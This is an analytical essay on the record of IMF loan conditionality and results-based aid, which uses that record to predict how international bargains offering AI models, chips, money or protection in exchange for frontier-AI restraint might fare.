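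The number of conditions did not fall, though the mindset may have changed. The 2007 evaluation counted an average of 17 structural conditions per programme per year in 2001–04, the same as in the four years before. *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (Kincaid 2018), a follow-up for the same office, lists some of the reasons. Donors, the World Bank and the EU used the IMF's conditions to monitor their own programmes, so removing one could upset somebody outside the IMF. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also blamed the 2002 guidelines, which left staff plenty of discretion and relied on the word "critical", a test that proved hard to apply. Specialists in an area such as bank supervision will probably consider reforms in that area critical.

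The evaluators graded 1,306 of the conditions, from 43 programmes, by how much lasting change each would bring if the government met it, and most would bring little. Fewer than 5% had high depth, meaning they required lasting changes such as privatisation or civil service reform. More than half had limited depth, such as a one-off change to a controlled price. The rest had little or no depth, such as announcing a plan. Governments met only about half of the conditions on time, and meeting them was weakly related to later reform in the same area.

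This last result is more damaging than the low compliance rate. If a government that meets its conditions reforms hardly more than one that doesn't, better compliance would not achieve much. The evidence is only a correlation, and "later reform" is hard to measure, but it suggests that 17 conditions a year produced little extra reform.

Streamlining did shift conditions towards the IMF's own specialities, such as taxes and public spending, where governments complied more often, and away from areas such as privatisation. The World Bank was supposed to handle those areas, but its conditions had moved away from them too, so some important reforms may have had no lender supporting them.

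### Why dropping the binding conditions changed little

The evaluators proposed a cap of perhaps four or five structural conditions a year and wanted the IMF to stop using structural benchmarks, which are non-binding. A majority of the Board thought a cap too rigid and wanted to keep the benchmarks. In 2009 the Board instead abolished binding structural conditions, hoping to reduce the number of waivers and the stigma of borrowing from the IMF, and to strengthen country ownership.

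Governments met structural conditions on time at least as often once a miss no longer blocked a payment. On-time compliance rose from 52% in 2003–07 to 57% in 2010–17, according to Kincaid. The IMF's 2018 review also found that the change had no effect on implementation. Its compliance rate is higher, at 82%, because it includes reforms that governments completed late.

The figures from before the change help to explain this. In 2003–07 governments met binding and non-binding structural conditions at the same rate. The binding conditions may have been harder to meet, which would hide some of the threat's effect. But the IMF was waiving many of them by then, so q was probably not much higher for them than for the non-binding ones, and the change had little threat to remove. Borrowers welcomed the change, but Kincaid found limited evidence that it had increased ownership or reduced stigma,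 as hoped.

The average number of IMF conditions per completed review fell by a third, from 9.3 in 2003–07 to 6.2 in 2010–17, but Kincaid found no change in the average per programme per year. The per-review average fell mostly because the IMF had dropped the binding conditions, and partly because it was completing more reviews a year. If a borrower with 18 conditions a year has three reviews instead of two, it has six conditions per review instead of nine, although its government has just as much to do.

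The number of conditions is also a poor measure of how much a programme demands. As IMF staff pointed out in 2007, a single serious reform can involve many steps, each with its own condition. A programme could halve its list by replacing eight steps towards selling the electricity company with one promise to publish a strategy, even though the promise requires much less. Something like the reverse happened in Serbia's 2015 programme. When deep conditions on state-owned companies ran into weak capacity and vested interests, the IMF turned some of them into a series of shallower ones, which made the list longer but the demands easier.

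The number of conditions rose again after reaching a low in 2009–11. The 2018 review reports that the average number of structural conditions in its sample, which runs to the end of 2017, was 30% higher than in the previous review, partly because the IMF had moved from short stand-by arrangements to longer loans meant for structural problems. The number of conditions still didn't seem to depend much on what a country could manage. Fragile states received about as many as other borrowers, and about half of fragile states' programmes went off track without completing all reviews.

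A shorter list of conditions isn't necessarily better. The 2018 review compared conditions with the weaknesses that IMF economists had identified in their regular reports on each country, and almost half of those weaknesses had no matching condition. Two-thirds of the unmatched weaknesses were wholly or partly in areas outside the IMF's main expertise, such as labour markets and corruption. Nearly everyone wants fewer conditions overall, but many, including outside groups, also want a specific one added. Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* (2026) called for more ambitious and enforceable anti-corruption measures.

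### Paying for results

If governments can satisfy conditions without changing much, a lender might do better to pay for outcomes instead of policy actions. The IMF considered this in its 2002 study of conditionality. Paying for outcomes would let governments choose their own methods, which should help ownership, and would reduce complaints about micromanagement. The lender also wouldn't need to know in advance which policy produces which result.

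The drawback is that results depend partly on luck. Suppose a government can run a real vaccination campaign for 30, which gives it a 70% chance of reaching an agreed coverage target. Without a campaign, the chance is 30%, because charities might do the work or families might bring their children in anyway. The government can instead stage a token campaign for 5, which satisfies the lender's inspectors but vaccinates nobody. The table shows the government's average gain under two kinds of contract.

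| Government's choice | Lender pays 40 for a campaign that passes inspection | Lender pays 80 if coverage reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real campaign | 10 | 26 |
| Token campaign | 35 | 19 |
| No campaign | 0 | 24 |

The government stages the token campaign under the first contract but runs the real one under the second, because there the real campaign raises its chance of payment by 40 percentage points. So q is 0.4, and the payment must be at least 75 to cover a cost of 30. With an honest inspector who could recognise a real campaign, the lender could get one for just over 30. It pays an average of 56 under the second contract, and the extra money means it doesn't have to trust the inspection.

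The government carries the risk. If it runs a proper campaign, it spends 30 and still has a three in ten chance of getting nothing. A government that did nothing would also be paid three times in ten. A poor country may refuse such a gamble even if it gains on average, especially because the money is most likely to disappear after a flood or an epidemic, when the country needs it most. Sri Lanka's missed reserves target had the same problem, because reserves are an outcome and a war in the Middle East affected them.

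This is why the IMF thought the idea suited its longer programmes better than short crisis loans. The IMF's conditions already mix outcomes with actions. Lenders can also reduce the risk by paying for each vaccinated child instead of setting a single target, or by advancing part of the money.

The World Bank introduced its version, Program-for-Results, in 2012. These loans support a government's own spending programme, and the Bank pays out part of the money each time the government meets an agreed indicator. An indicator can be an outcome, such as more births in clinics, or an action, such as completing an audit. Actions are safer for the borrower because it controls them, but a loan that pays mainly for actions resembles an ordinary conditional loan paid in instalments.

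Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff proposed a purer version in *Cash on Delivery* (2010). A donor would pay a fixed amount, say $200, for each additional child who finished primary school and took a test. The government alone would decide how to achieve this, and an independent party would check the numbers.

### What happened when donors paid for results

Checking the reported results matters a great deal. Gavi, an international fund for vaccines, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Stephen Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys suggested 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million on the survey figures. Poor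 records may explain some of the gap, but the scheme paid governments more when they overcounted.

*Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment to primary health-care providers for performance* (Paulin Basinga and colleagues, 2011) compared health centres paid for results with centres that received the same extra money unconditionally. This separated the effect of the incentive from the effect of the money. Births in health centres rose by 23%, and preventive visits by children under two rose by 56%. The shares of women who completed four prenatal visits and of children who were fully vaccinated did not improve. The payments worked best where they were large and staff could deliver the service easily, much as the compliance test would predict. These results may not carry over to national governments, because a president has far more political opponents than a clinic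 manager.

Evidence about national governments is thinner. In *Is Results-Based Aid More Effective than Conventional Aid?* (2018), Pedro Bernal, Pablo Celhay and Sebastian Martinez compared municipalities in El Salvador with different kinds of health funding. Relative to municipalities with only national funding, preventive services grew by about 20% with conventional aid and by 42% where the aid depended on results. The municipalities were not chosen at random, but the study compared changes over time, which removes any fixed differences between them. A British pilot paid Rwanda's government for additional pupils who reached their final exams, but its evaluators found no consistent effect. The payments were small relative to the education budget, so B was small too.

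Norway paid Guyana to hold back from something profitable, promising up to $250 million if it kept deforestation low. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions in a high forest cover, low deforestation country* (Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt, 2019) estimates that tree cover loss between 2010 and 2015 was 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, based on a comparison with other countries whose forests faced similar pressures. Losses rose again after the payments ended.

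This evidence comes from one country, and changes in the price of gold, which draws miners into the forest, could explain some of the pattern. Still, the later rise in deforestation is what we would expect if the money had been holding it down, and it resembles the way public wage bills rose again after the IMF dropped its conditions on them. Norway could also check the result easily by satellite instead of relying on Guyana's own figures.

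### The IMF's 2026 redesign

The review the IMF's Board concluded in September 2026 returns to several of these problems. Programmes should again contain only conditions essential to restoring stability, and the IMF will pilot a Medium-Term Structural Reform Strategy, which ranks reforms by priority and sets their sequence, as Channel Africa reports. Wider reforms would involve other lenders. Staff will also plan for bad outcomes and assess each programme when it ends.

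The instruction to limit conditions is now 26 years old, and earlier versions failed because individual departments and outside donors had reasons to add to the list. A strategy that forces staff to rank reforms and say which ones can wait could help. It could equally burden an overstretched finance ministry with another document to write. The Board seems aware of this danger and wants pilots before wider use.

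The most disputed part is the timing of budget cuts. Most directors supported making more of the adjustment early, where necessary and feasible. Several warned against recommending this generally, especially for low-income and fragile countries. The compliance test provides a reason for early cuts, since B is largest at the start of a programme. But making two years' cuts in one year raises C and can deepen a recession. The IMF's 2018 review had found that budget cuts often slowed growth more than projected, and it recommended more gradual programmes.

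Oxfam's *IMF-required austerity cuts quadrupled over past decade* (2026) compares 161 IMF arrangements approved between 2012 and mid-2025. The median budget balance improvement required by the IMF rose from 0.21% of GDP a year in 2012–17 to 0.85% in the later period. The median floor on social spending fell from 25% of current spending to 11%, although more programmes included one.

Oxfam calls the first figure austerity cuts, but a government can also improve its budget balance by raising taxes, which Oxfam recommends for the rich. The earlier median was low partly because over a third of programmes in the IMF's 2018 review planned to let deficits grow, and the later period includes the large deficits of the pandemic. So the fourfold increase doesn't show that the IMF became four times as harsh towards similar countries. The fall in the social spending minimums is more worrying. Some of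 it may come from narrower definitions of social spending in new programmes, but a minimum that covers a ninth of current spending still allows large cuts to schools and clinics.

On the day of the Board's last meeting, more than 130 organisations published a letter warning that early cuts would bring back the logic of structural adjustment. Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026) adds that the IMF had still not published the substance of its proposals. This complaint is awkward for the IMF because it tells borrowers to consult their citizens. After the decision, Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era* (2026) welcomed the Board's recognition that programmes should consider who bears the cost, but accused the Fund of dismissing the warnings.

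## What the lending record predicts for AI benefits offered in return for restraint

Researchers in AI governance have proposed bargains that resemble conditional loans. A state would agree to restraint, meaning it would limit or give up developing specified frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. In return, other countries would give it money, protection from attack, or access to their AI models or the chips that run them. Governments have little experience with such bargains, so the behaviour of the IMF, the World Bank and their borrowers is a useful guide to how these deals might go.

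### Models, chips, money and protection

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list the possible benefits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Countries with leading AI companies could share computing power, data and other ingredients of AI development, let others use their finished models, or hand over part of the profits. Most of the report is about economic development and fairness, but it also suggests that access could depend on joining international safety agreements.

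*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, models a deal between two rival countries. The country that is behind stops its research towards "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that would put its owner far ahead. The leader continues its research but shares its older discoveries as long as the other country holds back. If either cheats, the race resumes. The paper's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and all members promised to share civilian nuclear technology.

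*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that the state followed agreed safety rules. This is the mildest form of restraint, because a compliant state could still train frontier models under supervision.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It would also ban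 research that advances towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. States that stayed out would get no advanced chips and could not sell their AI services to members.

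No bargain of this kind appears to be in force as of December 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) covers exchanging views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

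The San Francisco Declaration, also from November, is closer to an exchange. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including the United States, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect AI supply chains and to stop sensitive technology from reaching other states unlawfully. Working groups will try to attract AI investment. The terms described in *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026) include no limit on the signatories' own AI development.

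### What access is worth when good models are free

In the compliance test q × B ≥ C, B is what the benefit adds to the state's best alternative. For access to an AI model, that alternative is usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months and the price of the best open model at 60% of the leader's. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the gap agrees with Raschka's.

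The gap is wider for some uses. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI announced the result in October in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That delay might matter a lot to a defence ministry but probably not to a ministry of education.

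Suppose the best proprietary model is worth 100 to a government and the best open one is worth 85. The government would then lose only 15 if the provider withdrew access, so B is 15. If the government would lose 30 by accepting restraint, a threat to withdraw access cannot persuade it to, even if the provider is certain to carry out the threat.

Chips are harder to replace than models. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, which Belfield places in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Open-weight models don't help much, because a country needs chips to run them. Each generation of chips also goes out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to compete must keep buying. For a state with serious AI ambitions, B is therefore probably much larger for chips than for models.

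This advantage could shrink if China becomes a rival supplier. Competition between lenders weakened their bargaining position during the Cold War and again when China gave aid to Africa. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates, according to InternetUA, that China could lead the world in large language models by 2030. Export policy can also keep B low. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends making the quality of the chips the United States sells China depend on the quality of China's own chips. Such a policy might preserve the American lead, but a buyer who already has chips of similar quality loses little if the sales stop.

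A supplier could also raise B by restricting something the market would have provided, then offering to lift the restriction. Dennis and colleagues call this a form of coercion. The IMF had no equivalent, since it did not create its borrowers' shortages of foreign currency. Belfield expects that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent such limits.

The benefits also differ in how easily a provider can take them back.

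| Benefit | When the provider can stop it | What the state keeps | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Within a day | Nothing of the model itself | Open-weight models, some months behind |
| A copy of the model | Never | The whole model | Open-weight models, some months behind |
| Chips | At the next delivery | Chips that date within a few years | Few other makers, or smuggling |
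| Money | At the next payment | Everything already paid | Other donors |
| A security assurance | At any time, though other allies would notice | Nothing | Another protector, or its own weapons |

### Who would cut a state off

A state loses a benefit after a breach only if the provider detects the breach and acts on it. If the provider detects half of all breaches and stops access in 60% of those cases, q is 0.3, assuming that a state that complies never loses access. The IMF could usually see whether a country had met its deficit target, and mainly had trouble deciding to withhold money. A provider of AI benefits may have trouble both detecting breaches and deciding to stop access.

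How hard it is for a provider to withdraw a benefit depends on the benefit. An American AI company that closes its service in one small country loses few customers. But if that country's hospitals and tax offices run on the service, the cut-off harms people who had no part in the breach, and the provider faces the Samaritan's dilemma. Dennis and colleagues worry that providers could exploit this dependence. The lending record also points to the opposite risk, that a decent provider will hesitate to withdraw a benefit many people have come to need.

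When a provider withholds chips, its own companies lose money. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, according to an article in Lawfare. The US government buys little from most large technology companies, so it can't easily replace lost exports with its own orders. Contractors in donor countries who depended on aid money lobbied for it to continue, and chipmakers have far more money at stake.

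The United States has already shown how hard it can be to keep withholding chips. In December 2025, President Trump decided to sell advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, warned that exporting these chips was "possibly decisive in the AI race" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the shift to fear of disrupted trade and criticizes Washington for getting little in return.

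The same article claims that China doesn't want the chips, but AI Frontiers cites reports of Chinese orders for more than two million H200s. China's leaders may want their companies to buy domestic chips while the companies prefer American ones. China had not promised restraint, so the United States was not excusing a broken promise. Still, the episode suggests that commercial and diplomatic costs can outweigh security fears even when officials say the stakes are enormous.

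Money has the opposite weakness, because a state may comply and never receive it. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so recipients would have good reason to doubt promises of AI money. Such doubts lower q, as they did when countries passed the Millennium Challenge Corporation's tests and then waited years for a grant.

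Stafford and Trager explain why a leading state might deliberately stop providing the promised benefits. While the other state holds back, the leader moves further ahead, until the other state is too far behind to restart the race. The leader then has no reason to keep providing benefits. The other state can foresee this and may refuse the deal. In their model, sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the leader always has to worry that the other state will restart the race.

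An automatic mechanism would be more credible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes proposals in which members jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt another's AI development by withholding its key. Members would not need to decide collectively, as the IMF's Board does, but one of them would still have to decide to withhold its key.

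### Security fears and the price of restraint

For most IMF borrowers, C came from people at home who would lose from a reform, such as Kenya's large maize farmers. AI restraint would have such opponents too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies to lobby their governments against joining an agreement, because they would have to compete with firms elsewhere that had no compliance costs.

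Most of C may come from abroad. A government that gives up frontier AI while its rival continues could be unable to defend itself against the rival's cyberattacks or weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade so that China agrees to mutual limits. For a great power in that position, C could exceed the value of any package of model access and chips.

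C also depends on what other states do, since a government may lose little by stopping if its rival stops too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that a leader that pauses loses its lead more slowly than one might expect, because a follower has less left to copy as it catches up. Lending offers no good parallel, since Tanzania's decision to keep its import licences did not make Kenya's president less safe.

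A security assurance works mainly by lowering C, because a state under an ally's protection has less need for its own advanced weapons. Stafford and Trager think such guarantees, along with civilian technology, helped make the nuclear treaty acceptable. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them, and it would therefore be a mistake to credit this to the technology alone.

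Beliefs about AI also affect C. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill its own citizens gains from not building it, as long as others don't build it either. In lending terms, it owns the policy and needs no benefit in return, though it may still want to inspect the others. Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Until that changes, the benefit would have to be a government's main reason to agree, and loans performed worst under that condition.

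### The first to join will mostly be states that were not going to build

Most early members of any such bargain will probably be states with no serious plans for frontier AI. Their C is close to zero, so even a small benefit is worth accepting. Cheap access is also worth most to poor countries, few of which could pay for a frontier training run. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 17% of monthly income per person in Ethiopia and 9% in India.

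This prediction deserves high confidence because the same selection effect appears throughout the lending record. Donors that rewarded good policies mostly paid governments that had adopted them for their own reasons, and many of the reforms attached to loans would have happened anyway. Signing a loan agreement was also easy, since the painful steps came later.

The nuclear treaty has the same problem. Stafford and Trager cite research that found members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but a government that never wanted the bomb had good reason to sign and collect the civilian technology. They also mention a historian who rejects the idea that the treaty was a bargain, because the United States shared nuclear technology with some countries outside it. If outsiders could get the benefit, q was low. It rose after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most suppliers began to require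 recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and there is evidence that this persuaded some states to join.

The model in the same paper suggests why offering benefits would change the behaviour of few states. In one worked example, both sides accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is only one discovery, the follower would rather race. If it is three or more, the leader sees too little danger to share anything. The exact numbers apply only to this example, but a country has to be a plausible competitor before anybody will offer it much to stop, and far enough behind that it would rather accept the offer than try to win.

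Countries that would never have built a frontier model can still be useful members, because a company that faces limits at home might otherwise move its researchers there to avoid them. But the number of members would be a poor measure of how much AI development the benefits had prevented.

The prediction would look wrong if several states with well-funded frontier projects and a secure chip supply joined in the first wave and shut down work already under way. A single such state would be weaker evidence, since it might have been about to stop for lack of money.

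### Allies and large customers will get easier treatment

Governments that matter to the provider will probably get softer terms and more forgiveness. The evidence for softer terms is good, since the IMF and the World Bank both asked less of governments that were politically useful or had another lender. An AI provider that wants to keep a friendly government from turning to a rival has the same reason to ask for less.

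Studies of IMF enforcement disagree about whether breaches are forgiven. The lending record therefore supports predicting easier terms with high confidence, but excused breaches with only moderate confidence.

Favouritism may be more common with AI benefits than in lending. The IMF's borrowers were seldom important customers of its shareholders' largest companies, but a state with enough chips to train a frontier model is likely to be one. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is a large buyer of advanced chips and has just signed the San Francisco Declaration. If inspectors found an unreported training run there, the US government would have to weigh the breach against chip sales and cooperation over China. It might well accept an explanation that it would reject from a country that bought no chips.

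Easier terms could also hide the problem, because an ally that negotiates a higher training limit from the start can comply fully and never need a violation forgiven.

A provider could prove this prediction wrong by cutting off an important ally or customer after a clear breach and keeping it cut off for a year or more, despite a visible loss of sales. A record of several breaches in which the provider's response depended on how serious each breach was, not on who committed it, would be better evidence than a single case.

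### Benefits that cannot be taken back will stop working

Once a state has received all the benefits it was offered, it will end any restraint it practised only to get them. This is among the safest predictions, because it follows from the compliance test and fits several separate cases. Governments let public wages rise again after the IMF dropped its wage conditions. Hungary weakened its courts after joining the European Union, and deforestation in Guyana rose after Norway's payments ended.

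The lending record applies most clearly to handing over copies of models. Dennis and colleagues note that once AI capabilities have spread widely, it can be practically impossible to restrict their use or recall them. A provider that hands over a model's weights as a reward can punish a later breach only by withholding the next model. A single large payment has the same weakness, and Stafford and Trager reject it because the recipient could take the money and keep racing.

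Chips are in between. A provider can't easily take back chips it has delivered, but they age, and the owner soon needs new ones. Belfield also discusses chips that would need a regular digital certificate to keep working, which would make them almost as easy to switch off as an online service. The idea still needs a lot of technical research.

In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader's leverage comes from discoveries it has not yet shared, so the deal can last as long as new ones keep coming. But each discovery it shares makes the recipient more capable, and the leader can't take that knowledge back. Some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Budget support also had an unwanted effect when it gave governments the money to postpone the reforms that lenders wanted.

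Recipients, unlike providers, will want access that can't be revoked. A government that builds its public services on a foreign model is vulnerable if the provider breaks its word, so it has good reason to demand a copy that nobody else can switch off. Poor countries with little bargaining power may have to accept revocable access, but the states whose restraint matters most can hold out for permanent access.

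It would count against the prediction if a state received the whole benefit at the start, could build frontier AI and still wanted to, but held back for many years. It would be hard to show that the state still wanted to, and restraint by a state that had lost interest would not test the prediction.

### A few terms that outsiders can check will hold better than a long list

IMF programmes with more binding conditions were more likely to stop permanently, and borrowers met numerical targets more often than structural ones. Norway could check Guyana's forests by satellite, but governments that reported their own vaccination figures overstated them. These findings support agreements with fewer conditions and terms that outsiders can measure. Moderate confidence seems right, because it is uncertain how much difference a long list of conditions makes.

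A limit on the size of training runs comes closest to a numerical target. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes it expensive and visible. Scher and colleagues would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors could check both rules by finding and monitoring the hardware.

Their ban on research is much harder to check. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. The lending record suggests that governments will break this part first, or satisfy it on paper while the research continues under another name. Kenya met a loan condition on maize on paper by reviewing its policy without changing it.

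Leaving out the research ban might still weaken the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of unrestricted research, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computing power today. States could then keep to an easily checked limit and still build what the agreement is meant to prevent. The IMF had a similar problem when it shortened its lists of loan conditions and left important weaknesses in borrowers' economies with no condition attached.

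This prediction would be less credible if long agreements outlasted short ones among states with similar ambitions, or if inspectors later found that members had obeyed a research ban about as faithfully as a limit on chips.

### Where restraint may be easier to secure than reform

An IMF borrower usually had to do something difficult, such as collect more tax or reform a railway, whereas restraint mostly means not doing something. Some IMF programmes stopped because the government had broken down, but a government in that condition is unlikely to train a frontier model. A drought or a fall in copper prices might explain a missed loan condition, but it wouldn't explain a training run. A state that breaks its promise of restraint will therefore have fewer believable excuses, which should make it easier for a provider to refuse to forgive it.

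The difference is smaller than it appears, because governments would also have to restrain companies and researchers. A state with weak police and no inspectors might host a forbidden project without wanting to. The high cost of frontier training limits this danger for now, but cheaper methods would increase it.

AI providers can also act faster than lenders could. The IMF normally waited for the next review, while a company can stop access to an online model on the day it learns of a breach. The IMF also had less to withhold after each payment. Access to a model is a continuing service, so the state has about as much to lose in the fifth year as in the first, as long as the provider's models remain better than the free ones.

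The biggest difference between lending and offering AI benefits may be the provider's motives. When Zambia kept a bad policy, no one in Washington was in danger. A provider that believes a forbidden AI project could threaten its own population has a much stronger reason to respond. Similarly, the European Union's refusal to admit badly governed candidates was believable partly because its members would have had to live with the consequences of admitting them.

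But fear may also make a provider cautious about cutting off the benefit, because a state that has lost it no longer has that reason to hold back. The provider might prefer to keep the service running and negotiate, especially if a cut-off would also force its inspectors to leave. Lenders reasoned similarly when they feared that a borrower would turn to a rival. So q could be higher or lower than it was in lending, and we can't tell which from the lending evidence.

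### Where the comparison makes the proposals look worse

Countries usually went to the IMF when they were running out of foreign currency and few others would lend to them, so B was large, at least for a while. The states most able to build frontier AI do not have this problem. Some are rich, and they can wait for a better offer or do without. If their economies come to depend on AI that only a few countries can supply, B will grow, but they would also have a stronger motive to build their own.

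Responding slowly to a violation is also riskier in an AI pause than in lending. If Ghana missed a target in December, the IMF could respond in July without much harm. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause in AI development, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which development stopped, and other countries have less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, countries can sustain a pause only until about month 19. Ghana's IMF programme lasted three years, and the halt that Scher and colleagues want could last for decades.

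Some of the proposals would do more than withhold benefits. The MIRI researchers propose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage against a state that was building superintelligence. Such threats could deter a state that no benefit would persuade. The record of conditional lending includes nothing comparable, so we can't use it to predict whether they would work.

The most serious difference from lending is that a few failures can defeat the purpose of an AI bargain. Lenders achieve most of what they want if seven of ten borrowers reform their tax systems, but a bargain may achieve very little if three of ten states still build a dangerous AI system.

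About 64% of the IMF programmes in the largest count avoided permanent interruption. If each of ten states had that chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, all ten would do so only about 1% of the time (0.64¹⁰). Each state would need to be about 93% reliable for a 50% chance that all ten keep their promises, and about 99% reliable for a 90% chance.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 64% may be too low for restraint, since many IMF programmes failed because of shocks that would not push a state into building AI. It may also be too high, because it counts programmes in which the IMF waived broken conditions, and a waived breach could be fatal here. States would also not act independently, since a state might cheat if it saw a rival cheat, or feel safe enough to comply if it saw everyone else comply. The result also depends heavily on the number of states. If only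 three of the ten could build the system, the chance that all three comply would be about 26%.
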